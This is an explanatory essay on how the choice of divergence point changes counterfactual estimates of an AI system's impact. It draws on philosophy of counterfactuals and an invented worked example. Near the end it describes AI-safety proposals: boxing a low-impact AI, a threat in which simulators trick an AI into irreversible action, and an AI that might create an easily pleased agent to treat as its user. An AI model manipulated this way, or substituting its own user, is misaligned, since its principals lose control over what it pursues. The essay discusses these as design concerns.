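# Choosing the divergence point for counterfactuals about an AI system's existence or action

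## What is a divergence point, and why does the choice matter?

To judge what difference an artificial intelligence (AI) system made, one compares what happened with an imagined history without the system, or one in which it behaved differently. The divergence point is the moment when the imagined history first differs noticeably from the real one. That moment could be the day somebody conceived the system, the training run that produced it, its release to users, or a single decision it made in use. The choice matters because the same system, with the same record, can be judged a large benefit using one divergence point and a harm using another.

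### The basic terms

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone. Claims of the same form about AI, such as "if this company hadn't built it, someone else would have", are often much harder to dismiss.

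Philosophers have long tied counterfactuals to causation. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes, and the window shatters. The window would not have shattered if Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, but it would have shattered even if Billy hadn't tied his shoes. That is a reason to count her throw, but not his shoe-tying, as a cause. Most philosophers now think this simple test needs refinement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but it remains the usual starting point.

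Describing how much difference something made requires two more terms. The baseline is the imagined world that we compare with the actual one. Influence is the actual outcome minus the baseline outcome, so it is positive when the actual world did better. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change the world as little as possible, calls the baseline a "default world". It treats choosing the baseline as a separate problem from measuring the gap between two worlds and from predicting what an action will do.

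Suppose that strict laws fix every event, given the events before it. Then a world in which the developers cancelled the system, and in which the same laws hold without exception, must differ from ours at every earlier time too. In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Bennett (1984) describes the resulting choice between accepting a past that differs all the way back and keeping the actual past but letting one event break an actual causal law. The philosopher David Lewis chose the second option, and philosophers call the law-breaking event a miracle.

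The "miracle" at a divergence point can be a small event. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) considers what would have happened if President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles. He takes a world exactly like the actual one until shortly before Nixon would have pressed it, lets a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, and from then on lets events follow the ordinary laws. He defends this approach with a ranking of the ways in which worlds can differ. For an AI system, the miracle might be an idea that never occurs to a founder, or a manager who says no instead of yes.

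Lewis also allows a counterfactual history to diverge shortly before the event in question. Moving a match a foot to the striking surface takes time, so a history in which somebody strikes it at noon has to begin to differ a little before noon. Similarly, if a system never reaches its users, somebody decides before launch day, for some reason, not to release it. The divergence point is therefore the moment of the first noticeable difference, which may come before the event one asks about.

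People who work with causal models do a similar job using interventions. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each depends on the others. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from its usual causes, leaves the other equations alone, and recomputes everything downstream. Those other mechanisms stay the same, but the facts they produce may change. For example, a competitor might follow the rule "sell if nobody else has the market". It sold nothing in actual history because the leading system had the market. If an intervention removes that system, the rule still applies, so the competitor sells.

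### Existence and action

The question "What difference did the system make?" can be about the system's existence or its action. If it is about existence, the baseline contains no such system, or at least none in use. If it is about the action, the baseline contains the system and everything it did up to the decision at issue, and departs from actual history only at that decision.

This distinction came up when Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define an AI that would change the world very little. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. To make that world well defined, they imagined the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The divergence point is then a specific physical event, in which the gas either blocks the signal or lets it through.

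A baseline without the system has a drawback, though, because people who can see that an AI is running may behave differently for that reason alone, whatever the AI decides. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore proposed sealing the AI in a box, mainly so that nobody outside could tell whether it was on. Any visible impact would then come from its decisions, not its existence. A commercial system isn't hidden in this way, so its presence affects rivals and investors before it has decided anything, and the baseline counts all of those effects as the system's influence.

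They also note in a footnote that if the signal failed, the designers would probably just try again. Blocking one signal would then only delay the AI's start a little. A scenario in which the AI never starts needs a further assumption, such as that the designers give up.

Naiff and Goel's baselines divide in much the same way. In one, the agent has never acted; in another, it has acted as it did until now but does nothing from here on. Doing nothing is a poor default for the action question. If a self-driving car is about to enter a curve, doing nothing means a crash, so almost any steering looks good by comparison. Anyone asking about an action therefore has to specify what the system would have done instead.

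The two questions also differ in how well an analyst can check the answers. With a simulator, the analyst can get real evidence for a counterfactual by resetting the system to a chosen state, changing one thing and running it forward, as *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes. This may be impossible for an agent acting in the real world. The analyst then has to rely on knowledge of a population of similar agents, and can't make a meaningful claim without a suitable one. Questions about existence nearly always have this weaker support, because even an engineer who can replay one of a system's decisions can't reset the industry to a time before someone had the idea for the system.

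### The example of system S

An invented case shows how much the choice of divergence point can affect the result. Developers conceive system S in month 0, start training it in month 12 and deploy it in month 18. S then yields 100 units of benefit a month, counted until month 30. In month 25 it makes one error, which reduces the total by 50 units. The actual total is 12 × 100 − 50 = 1,150. Another company is due to release a rival system in month 24 that would yield 90 units a month on its own. The rival adds nothing while S is in use, because customers need only one such system.

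Suppose nobody ever conceives S. The people and money S would have used are free, and enough of them go to the rival that it starts earlier, at month 20. The rival then works for ten months and produces 900 units. Against this baseline, S's influence is 1,150 − 900 = +250.

Now suppose that the developers conceive S as they did, but the training run fails and they repeat it. S arrives in month 20, and the repeated run happens to produce a version without the error. Ten months at 100 units give 1,000, so the influence is +150. Since S is present in this baseline too, the figure measures the effect of the actual training run relative to the one that would have replaced it. The actual run delivered S two months sooner, which added 200 units, but it also produced the error, which reduced the total by 50.

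Or suppose that training succeeds and the developers then withhold S for good. By month 18 they have spent the money and the time, so the rival gets no help and arrives in month 24 as planned. Six months at 90 units a month gives 540 units, so the influence of S is +610.

Last, leave everything as it was except the error in month 25. The baseline is 1,200 and the influence is −50.

| What is different | Month of divergence | Baseline total | Influence | What the figure measures |
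|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody conceives S | 0 | 900 | +250 | The whole project, including the people and money it took up |
| The training run fails and the developers repeat it | Between 12 and 18 | 1,000 | +150 | This training run against its replacement |
| The developers withhold S for good | 18 | 540 | +610 | The release of a finished system |
| S does not make the error | 25 | 1,200 | −50 | One action |

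As the divergence date gets later, the result goes from +250 down to +150, up to +610, and down again to −50, so even its sign depends on the date chosen. A later divergence does not necessarily give a smaller figure, because it keeps more of actual history in place, including whatever the project had already done. By month 18, the work on S has delayed the rival by four months, and the baseline in which the developers withhold S keeps that delay. Four months of the rival at 90 units a month come to 360, which is the difference between +250 and +610.

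Adding the figures would be a mistake because the +610 already includes the effect of the error. If S had never made the error, releasing S would have been worth +660.

All four figures can be correct, because they are answers to different questions. A funder deciding whether to back projects like S needs the first figure, while a board deciding whether to release a finished system needs something closer to the third. Someone investigating the error needs the last. The company and a critic may agree on every fact even if the company announces that S was worth 610 units and the critic replies that it did 50 units of harm.

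Lewis discusses a similar question, whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults had he been in command in Korea. Lewis thought it right to say either, "though not to say both together", because each answer resolves the vagueness in the supposition differently. The figures for S are likewise compatible as long as each is stated with its own supposition, which a bare "S made a difference of 610" leaves out.

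Real cases are also messier than this one, because a small change has effects nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. It serves him apricots instead of biscuits, so he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They do not want to call that high impact, since many other small things could have swung the election, and they suggest counting only predictable changes. The totals for S are likewise best read as expected outcomes, with the accidents averaged out.

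### Saying how the system goes missing

The phrase "if S had not existed" doesn't specify when the imagined history diverges from the actual one. Some theories judge a counterfactual by the chances shortly before events settled that its if-clause was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about these theories, which is that it is hard to identify when events settled, for example, that cats cannot talk. For S, one could defend the month of its conception, the end of its training or the day of its release.

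Even specifying the month of divergence is not enough to fix the baseline. The baseline in which nobody conceives S is 900 only because some of the freed people and money go to the rival. If all of them had gone into banking, the rival would have come in month 24, the baseline would have been 540 and the influence +610, with the divergence still in month 0. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) handles this kind of problem by including the assumption in the question. One can ask how a system would have performed with a different model, or how it would have performed with that model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The second question may well have a different answer.

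Epidemiologists have argued over the same point. Their stock example is the claim that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year, which suggests that there would have been 100,000 fewer deaths without obesity. The claim doesn't specify how obesity would have been eliminated. As *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts, the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman pointed out that exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently even if they remove the same amount of weight. On their view, a causal claim has meaning only with a specific intervention in mind. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* takes the complaint about vagueness further, adding that it matters whether people lose the weight from the waist or the hips.

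One objection to such a strict demand, in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, is that it would have epidemiologists study only interventions rather than causes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends the view that causal relations exist whether or not anyone manipulates anything, and that manipulations are just a convenient way to find out about them.

For AI systems, the objectors seem right that one can say S had effects without first saying how S might have failed to exist. But anyone who wants to put a number on a system's existence has to specify when and how the system is removed from history, and who is then free to do something else. On the figures for S, if the comparison is with a history in which the project never began, S's existence is worth either 250 or 610 units, depending only on where its staff would have gone.

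## What do theories of counterfactuals say about when history should change?

Philosophers have argued for fifty years about when an imagined history should diverge from the actual one. Many arrive at roughly the same rule, which is that the two histories should match until shortly before the supposed change, and events should unfold from there. They disagree about why the rule holds and exactly what stays the same. This disagreement hardly affects the answer for a single action, but the rule itself gives odd results when applied to the existence of something that took years to build.

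### The past or the laws

If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix every later event, including how many times you blinked while reading the previous paragraph. So if you had blinked once more, the distant past or the laws would have been different, even though it seems obvious that both would have been the same.

Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) sets this out as a formal argument and considers four responses. The first is to accept that the supposition is absurd in a deterministic world, so that no sensible counterfactual about an extra blink is possible. The second is to deny that whatever follows from things that would have been true would itself have been true. The third is to hold that the actual laws would not all have held, and the fourth is to hold that the past would have been different. Dorr finds the first response incredible,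 because people given a good description of some dominoes can work out which ones would make a bell ring if they fell, in much the same way whether or not the laws are deterministic.

Nobody knows whether our own laws are deterministic. Quantum mechanics doesn't rule it out, since, as Holguín and Teitel (2024) point out in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, two of its leading interpretations, many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic. If chance does play a part at the right moment, an imagined history can diverge from the actual one without breaking any law. Armstrong and Levinstein sent the start signal through an unstable gas to make this kind of divergence possible.

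### Lewis's four criteria

Lewis allows a small violation of the laws of nature. On his theory, a counterfactual is true, roughly, if its second half holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where its first half holds. Critics objected that this seems to give the wrong result for some counterfactuals. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire is much more like ours than a world in ruins is, so the theory seems to predict that there would have been no war.

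Lewis replied that offhand impressions of similarity are the wrong guide. He started from counterfactuals that everybody accepts and asked what standard of similarity would make them true. He came up with four criteria, in falling order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches actual history exactly as large as possible.
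3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

Lewis tests these criteria on several histories in which Nixon presses the button. He wants the closest to be the one in which a small miracle in Nixon's brain leads him to press it and the missiles then fly. A history without any miracle does worse on the second criterion because, given determinism, it differs from ours at every moment.

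In another possible history, a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. This prevents the war but gains no further exact match with actual history, because traces of the button press remain. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, and light from the scene is already travelling into space. The extra miracle therefore counts against this history, and its approximate likeness to actual history counts for almost nothing. Restoring an exact match from then on would take further miracles to remove every trace. Removing a fingerprint, a memory and a sound on a tape would require many different violations of the laws of nature in many places, which the first criterion forbids.

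The criteria also explain why the divergence comes late. Each hour it moves closer to the button press adds an hour in which the counterfactual history exactly matches the actual one. It must still come slightly before the press to leave time for a transition, like the time a matchstick needs to reach the striking surface. Lewis adds that there may be no fact about how the transition would have gone. If an engineer had switched a system off at noon, it may be neither true nor false that she would have done so because of a phone call.

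Keeping the past fixed rules out a tempting kind of argument that Lewis calls back-tracking. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks people sometimes reason this way, and correctly, but soon return to the ordinary reading, in which the quarrel happened and Jim somehow overcame his pride.

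The same choice comes up for system S, the invented case in which a release in month 18 was worth 610 units. Suppose the developers had withheld S. Somebody might argue that they would have done so only if the safety tests had gone badly, in which case S would have been a worse system and the world would have lost little. The figure of 610 assumes the ordinary reading, in which the tests went as they actually did and the developers withheld S anyway.

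Lewis relied on the claim that leaving actual history takes only a small miracle while rejoining it takes a big one, rather than writing the direction of time into his criteria. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that this claim is often false. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. If the laws are run backwards from the state of the world at 8:05, the egg uncooks and leaps back into its shell, which requires precisely coordinated motion in the pan and the air. Shifting a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 ruins that coordination. The egg then stays in the pan as the laws run backwards, so in this history Gretta never cracked it. This history contains one small miracle, at 8:05, and matches actual history exactly from then on. Lewis's criteria therefore give no reason to prefer a history that diverges before 8:00.

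This damages Lewis's explanation more than the practice he wanted to explain, because an analyst can stipulate that the past stays as it was. Lewis considered such a stipulation and granted that it works for ordinary suppositions about a particular time, but he thought it too rigid for a general theory, partly because it rules out time travel by definition.

### The system that vanishes at noon

Now suppose that S had not existed at noon today. In the history that matches ours for longest, S exists until just before noon. A few extra neurons fire in an administrator's brain, which is a very small miracle, and she wipes the disks at 11:59. At noon, users are seeing error messages and engineers are looking for a backup.

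People who ask what the world would be like without S almost always mean a world in which nobody built it, not one in which it suddenly vanishes. Holguín and Teitel discuss the reverse case, in which something suddenly appears. Two people in New York in early July say that if they were at Wimbledon right now, they would be enjoying the tennis. Listeners imagine a history that diverges from the actual one early enough for the two to have flown there. Philosophers call this stretch of altered history a ramp. Without it, the past would stay fixed until this very moment, so the two would have crossed the Atlantic in under a second, and they ought to say that they would be bewildered or dead.

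Bennett gives an older example with the same structure in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*. He says that if Adlai Stevenson had been President in 1953, he would have won the election in 1952. Bennett wanted a theory that lets us say this together with a claim about what Stevenson would have done about Vietnam. He objects that Lewis's standards allow for the claim about Vietnam but not the one about the election. Similarly, we would like to say that if S had not existed today, nobody would have trained it, and then ask what its rivals would be doing.

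In *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*, Nolan considers a driver who might have left the motorway one exit earlier. She would have changed lanes and signalled first, so the history has to differ a little before the turn. Nolan calls the question of exactly how much run-up to include tricky and unsolved, and says the details don't matter for his purposes. They matter a good deal for counterfactuals about the existence of something that took eighteen months of work to make.

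The measured influence of S depends heavily on when the deletion happens. If an administrator permanently deletes S at the start of month 20, the world keeps the 200 units that S has already produced, gets nothing for four months, and then gets 540 from the rival. The baseline is 740 and the influence of S is +410. If she deletes it at the start of month 26 instead, S has produced 750 units after its error, and the rival, which is already on the market, adds another 360. The baseline is 1,110 and the influence is +40. Both influence figures exclude what S did before the deletion and measure only the value of continuing to have S from that date on. That value is useful to somebody deciding whether to switch S off, but it isn't what "the difference S made" usually means.

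Dropping the reference to noon and saying "if nobody had ever built S" only partly helps. Lewis admits that the simple method of joining a changed present to the actual past can't handle suppositions without a date, such as "If Collett had ever designed a Pacific" (Collett was a locomotive engineer, and a Pacific is a type of steam engine). His four criteria do apply to such cases, but they still favour the longest exact match with actual history. The latest change that would leave S unbuilt is somebody stopping the training run just before it finishes, which puts the baseline at about 540. Lewis's criteria therefore make "if nobody had ever built S" very close to "if the developers had withheld S", and anyone who wants to consider the world in which the project never began has to specify that explicitly.

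### The stolen coat

The preference for late divergence also fails in a much simpler case. John Pollock left his coat in a restaurant and nobody stole it. *The coat problem* describes a version in which a thief had two equally good chances to take it, at 1:00 and at 1:30. A thief at 1:30 would have sold the coat to a pawnbroker. The history with the later theft matches ours for half an hour longer. If we always choose the latest divergence, we must conclude that the coat would have gone to the pawnbroker if somebody had stolen it. Nothing about the coat or the thieves supports that conclusion, since the two chances were equally good.

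Developers can abandon an AI system at many points, such as at the first budget review, after a failed run, or at the meeting that approves its release. The latest-divergence rule places the abandonment at the last of these, but someone who says "if they had abandoned it" hasn't said that it would have happened then.

Bennett's *A Philosophical Guide to Conditionals* (2003) calls the point where an imagined history branches off a fork. In the solution Schwarz describes in *A fork time puzzle*, when a supposition covers an interval such as "last night", the fork tends to come before the whole interval, so both thefts are still possible at the fork. A reader's comment on Schwarz's post quotes a looser rule from Bennett's book, which asks only for "a latest admissible fork" and lets two forks both count as latest if they are not considerably far apart in time. That rule is reasonable for thefts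 half an hour apart, but it can hardly cover a budget review in month 3 and a release meeting in month 18.

Schwarz once thought that the early fork settled the matter but now doubts this, because the early fork conflicts with an inference that looks plainly valid. Suppose that a theft on the earlier occasion would have led to some result, that a theft on the later occasion would have led to it too, and that there were no other occasions. The inference is that a theft last night would have led to that result. But the early-fork view puts the fork for "if somebody had stolen it on the later occasion" just before that occasion, and the fork for "if somebody had stolen it last night" at the start of the night. A history that leaves ours at the start of the night and contains only the later theft may differ in other ways by the time the thief arrives, so the theft may not lead to the same result.

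An early fork can also allow back-tracking. In the example of Jim and Jack, someone might say that if Jim had asked for help yesterday morning or today, Jack would have helped. This sounds false to Schwarz, since Jack would have refused today, after the quarrel. But if history forks yesterday morning, before the quarrel, then the histories in which proud Jim asks today are plausibly ones without a quarrel, and the claim comes out true. If conversational context set the fork, regardless of the if-clause, that would save the inference about thefts, but Schwarz doesn't see how it would help with Jim, and he ends by saying that he is not sure what to think.

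Anyone measuring an influence can easily avoid the puzzle by giving a separate figure for each occasion, rather than evaluating "if they had abandoned S" as a single supposition. If a single number is necessary, they can average the figures, weighting each occasion by how likely it was. The weights are then an explicit assumption that others can dispute.

### Keeping the laws

Dorr thinks Lewis was wrong to allow miracles, or exceptions to the laws of nature. On Dorr's view, if you had blinked once more, the laws would still have held, and history would have been very slightly different all the way back. Bennett had already asked in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* why a theory should not ban miracles, and he found no cogent answer in Lewis's first book on the subject.

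Lewis's later paper does contain an argument. It is hard to imagine, he says, how two deterministic worlds like ours could stay just a little different for long, since little differences have so many opportunities to grow. A world without miracles in which Nixon presses the button might therefore have a wildly different past. Dorr agrees that differences grow quickly. His reply is that one can always start with a smaller one. In our best deterministic theories the later state of the world depends continuously on the earlier one. Write Φ(x, p) for the state that the laws produce x seconds after state p, and d for the distance between two states. If p is the actual initial state, then for any stretch of time t and any tolerance ε, there is a neighbourhood of p such that every state p′ in it satisfies

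d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t.

If the past is finite, some lawful history stays as close to ours as one likes for as long as one likes. Continuity guarantees this closeness, but we must also assume that one of these near-copies goes on to contain an extra blink. That assumption is plausible because small differences grow, which Lewis saw as a problem.

Dorr also argues that a near-copy of our past is enough for ordinary reasoning. For example, we might judge that if John had forgotten his breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months. That judgement relies on John's earlier breakfasts, which are the same in a near-copy of our past even if some molecules are in different positions.

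On Dorr's view, the imagined history differs from ours at every moment, so there is no earliest moment of difference. The earliest moment at which anybody could notice a difference is still enough for a divergence point. The totals for S are the same whether the developers stop in month 18 because of a miracle or because of an imperceptible difference at the beginning of the universe.

The two views lead to different choices in some exotic bets, which Gallow uses against both views in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. In one, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take A. But according to causal decision theory, you should choose whatever would bring about the best expected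 outcome, and on Lewis's view that is B. If you take A, you get $10, but if you had taken B, there would have been a miracle and you would have got $11. If you take B, you get $1, but if you had taken A, there would have been a miracle and you would have got nothing. Either way, B comes out $1 ahead. Dorr's view has the same problem with bets on the initial state of the universe.

Gallow keeps both claims that seemed obvious at the start: if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated a law, and the universe would have begun in the same state. To avoid contradiction, he gives up the principle that if two things would each have been true, whatever they jointly entail would also have been true. Nolan also tries to keep both the laws and the past, by evaluating the counterfactual in impossible worlds, where contradictory claims can both be true.

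Gallow's account seems to give up a lot for this purpose, since computing a baseline mostly consists of drawing joint consequences. Perhaps those inferences would fail only when someone combined the complete laws with the complete initial state, which no analyst does. But then the account's advantage is equally remote from practice, because nobody assessing an AI system is going to bet on a miracle.

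### How much depends on context

Holguín and Teitel think that the dispute between friends and opponents of miracles rests on a mistake. Each side defends a principle meant to hold in every context, either that the laws would have been the same or that the past would have been. They think speakers ignore the laws in some contexts and the past in others, so neither principle is true. They also reject weakened versions of these principles, including the one on which only the large-scale past, of tables and countries, stays fixed. They see no way to save the debate by restricting the contexts, because any restriction either makes one side trivially right or leaves a question too esoteric to interest anyone outside the debate.

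A case that Gallow takes from Frank Jackson shows this kind of shift. You stand on top of a tall building with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live. Gallow explains that I hold fixed the lack of a net, while you hold fixed your lack of a death wish. Neither of us has made an error.

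Appealing to the most natural reading of a counterfactual doesn't settle which history to use when people disagree about what it means. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, notes that philosophers usually justify a method for evaluating counterfactuals by showing that its results match our intuitive judgements or English usage. This works well enough for buttons and matches, where people's judgements agree. Judgements about an AI system differ, since a funder and a board member can mean different histories by "without S", and a method that matched usage would reproduce the disagreement.

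So the case against a single correct divergence point seems strong, at least for existence. But some choices are still worse than others. The purpose of a comparison determines what to hold fixed, and given that purpose, a particular history can be plainly wrong. For example, if the board wants to know the effect of its release decision, a baseline in which the rival hired S's engineers in month 2 is a mistake.

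### Interventions in a causal model

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, the person asking the question chooses the variable at which history diverges and intervenes on it. The intervention cuts that variable off from its usual causes, which serves the same purpose as Lewis's miracle without requiring anyone to specify which law failed or whose neurons fired.

The model for S can be very small. C is 1 if somebody conceives S and 0 if not, D is 1 if the developers release it and 0 if not, R is the month the rival arrives, and B is the total benefit.

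- D = C
- R = 24 if C = 1, and 20 if C = 0
- B = 1,150 if D = 1, and 90 × (30 − R) if D = 0

Setting C to 0 leaves all three equations in place, and they give D = 0, R = 20 and B = 900. This is the baseline for a project that never began. Setting D to 0 deletes the equation D = C and leaves C at its actual value of 1. The rival then arrives in month 24 and B is 540, which is the baseline for a finished system that stays unreleased. Neither calculation requires comparing worlds for similarity.

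The modeller has to make the choices that made the problem hard. One is to treat C and D as separate variables. A cruder model with a single variable for whether S exists needs one arrival month for the rival in S's absence, and the modeller's choice of month determines the answer. The modeller also has to judge whether the equation for R would still hold after the change, and specify what happens in place of a release, which might be a two-month delay rather than a permanent refusal.

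An intervention can also make the system vanish suddenly. If a model has one variable for whether S exists at 11:59 and another for whether it exists at noon, setting the noon variable to 0 makes S disappear within a minute. Lewis required a transition period, but Pearl's models include one only if the modeller adds variables for it and intervenes on an early one.

### What stays fixed after the divergence

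Besides facts from before the divergence, the imagined history seems to keep some later ones. The standard example comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Somebody offers you a bet that a coin will land heads, and you decline. The toss is a matter of pure chance, and the coin lands heads. Most people think that the same toss would have landed heads if you had bet, and that you would have won.

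Lewis's first three criteria don't give this answer. Once you accept the bet, the imagined history no longer matches ours exactly, however the coin falls, and tails breaks no more laws than heads. The only advantage of heads is that it makes the later history a little more like ours, and Lewis gave such approximate similarity little or no weight. He wrote that Morgenbesser's case seems to require that approximate similarity count for something, while cases from Pavel Tichý and Frank Jackson seem to require that it count for nothing, and that he would like to know why.

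In Tichý's example, a man always wears his hat when the weather is bad and leaves it to chance when the weather is good. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing it. We can't say whether he would be wearing it if the weather had been good, even though a history with the hat on is more like ours than one without it.

A causal account handles both cases. The weather influences whether the man wears his hat, so the actual fact about the hat doesn't carry over. Your bet doesn't influence the coin, so the actual result carries over. Gallow defines a causal counterfactual as one that holds fixed whatever the supposition does not causally influence. In Pearl's models, likewise, the chance inputs keep their actual values and only what lies downstream of the intervention changes. Engineers do something similar when they replay a simulation with the same random numbers.

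So we have to know whether it would have been the same toss. If you had accepted the bet and then insisted on tossing the coin yourself, it would have been a different toss, and nobody could say how it would have landed.

For S, the distinction can change the estimated influence by hundreds of units. Suppose the rival had to pass a final test in month 23, with an even chance of passing, and failure would have ended the project. In fact it passed. If the developers withhold S in month 18, and the test doesn't depend on whether S is on sale, the rival still passes in the counterfactual. The baseline is 540 and the influence of S is +610, as before. An analyst who instead averaged over both possible test results would get a baseline of 270 and an influence of +880, and so would credit S with insuring the world against a failure that did not happen.

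If nobody ever conceives S, however, the rival's developers have more people and money, start earlier and build a somewhat different system, which takes its test in month 19. That test is a different toss, and actual history doesn't show how it would have gone. If the chances were still even, the expected baseline is 450 instead of 900, and the influence of S is +700 instead of +250. Moving the divergence from month 18 back to month 0 means we can no longer hold fixed the test result or any other later fact that the conception of S influenced.

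## What is measured if the system is never conceived?

If history diverges before anyone has thought of system S, the baseline lacks everything S did and everything else that came from the project. The project's engineers work elsewhere and its investors fund something else. The methods that S's developers published stay unknown until another group finds them. Rivals that hurried, changed their plans or gave up because of S do none of those things. The resulting influence figure includes all these differences, so it measures the project's influence more than the system's.

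These other effects can be large even if the system never runs. In the invented case, the project delayed the rival by four months. Suppose S's developers set the rival back five months by hiring people it needed, and sped it up by one month by publishing a method in month 8. If they had then withheld S for good, the project would still have left the world 360 units worse off.

### Idea, funding, design and go-ahead

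"Conception" can refer to several events. Somebody has the idea for S in month 0, a funder commits the money in month 3, the team settles on a design in month 6, and a manager approves the training run in month 12. Any of these could have gone differently, and each change leaves different effects of the project in place.

If the idea never occurs to anyone, the baseline is 900 units, as before. If the funder refuses, the founder still has the idea. Suppose she takes it to the rival, which then finishes in month 19 and produces 990 units. If the team chooses another design, it still releases a system in month 18. Suppose that system yields 95 units a month and makes the same damaging error, for a total of 1,090 units. If the manager refuses to approve training, the rival has already lost two months to the hiring and gained one from the published method, so it finishes in month 21 and produces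 810 units.

| What goes differently | Month | What the baseline keeps | Baseline total | Influence of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the idea | 0 | Nothing from the project | 900 | +250 |
| The funder refuses | 3 | The idea, which goes to the rival | 990 | +160 |
| The team picks another design | 6 | The team, its money and a similar system | 1,090 | +60 |
| The manager refuses to approve training | 12 | A year of hiring and the published method | 810 | +340 |

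Removing the founder's idea is the only change that removes every effect of the project, but it is also the hardest to specify. If the idea doesn't occur to her one day, it may well occur to her a few days later. As with Armstrong and Levinstein's blocked start signal, the analyst has to add that nobody tries again.

### Kosoy's definition of a precursor

Each of the four events depended on somebody who could have acted otherwise. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), has formally defined such agents, which she calls precursors. Her definition relies on a framework meant for AI systems that reason about a universe containing themselves, which Kosoy and Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

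A hypothesis in this framework, written Θ, is a joint belief about the physical universe and the outputs of all computer programs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Kosoy explains the idea in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If the physical world would look completely different depending on whether a program outputs 0 or 1, the universe is running that program. If the world would look the same, one can't be sure that it is. For example, a program that chooses the number on a screen passes the test, because a different output would put a different number there.

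An agent is then a program that receives a history of observations and actions, returns the next action, and pursues some goal reasonably well. To find out whether an agent H is a precursor of an AI called G:

1. Take a hypothesis Θ in which H and G both exist.
2. Pick any policy σ that H might follow, whether or not H actually follows it.
3. Apply the counterfactual "H follows σ" to Θ.
4. Check whether the universe still runs G's source code. If it doesn't, H is a precursor of G in Θ.

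One such policy is enough to make H a precursor of S, however unlikely H was to follow it. The founder, the funder, the designers and the manager are all precursors, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable at the right moment. A policy covers everything an agent ever does, so σ can depart from H's actual behaviour at any time. The definition therefore identifies agents but not dates, and an analyst can't use it to decide which of the four events to treat as the conception.

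Kosoy told Filan that the bridge transform never makes an agent certain that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal it running somewhere. So "doesn't run" in step 4 presumably has to mean that Θ no longer implies that G runs.

### What the definition is for

Kosoy introduced precursors in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for an AI that works out which people brought it into existence, infers what they want from their behavior, and helps them get it. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI lists its precursors. It discards the hypothesis if any of them are definitely not humans, animals or earlier AI systems. Otherwise, it decides which precursors are human and follows some combination of their goals.

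Discarding hypotheses defends against an attack in which agents in another universe might simulate everything the AI sees, hoping it will conclude that it lives in their simulation. If it believed this, they could control its predictions and trick it into doing something irreversible. But in a hypothesis where simulators created the AI, the simulators are among the AI's precursors, so the AI can identify the hypothesis by their presence and discard it.

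Limiting the AI to precursors also stops it from creating an easily pleased agent and treating that agent as its user, since an agent that exists only because of what the AI does cannot be a precursor. To exclude remote precursors such as the cat, Kosoy suggests choosing the nearest one, roughly the agent whose actions and observations are linked to the AI's with the least delay.

A later version of the proposal, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives that second idea more prominence. It identifies the user by a short, tight causal loop early in the AI's history, in which the user sees all of the AI's outputs and the AI sees many of the user's. Its list of steps contains no separate test for precursors. Both versions are informal, and one of Kosoy's main concerns about PreDCA was that the definition of precursors might have major conceptual holes.

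### When the hypothesis already settles who builds the AI

Kosoy herself pointed out that the definition may fail to detect H as a precursor of G if Θ implies that H creates G, even though H is intuitively as clear a precursor as there could be. A puzzled reader asked why one couldn't suppose that H had followed the policy "do not create G", in which case G's code wouldn't run.

Kosoy replied that the framework can't handle that supposition. A hypothesis is a set of measures, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one. To suppose that something happens, one keeps only the measures that give zero probability to its not happening. If every measure in the set puts all its weight on histories in which H creates G, the only one left is the measure that gives zero to everything, which describes no world. The method works when there is Knightian uncertainty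 about the event, meaning that the hypothesis doesn't assign it a single probability. Kosoy thinks it safe to assume such uncertainty about one's own future actions, but not about everything else.

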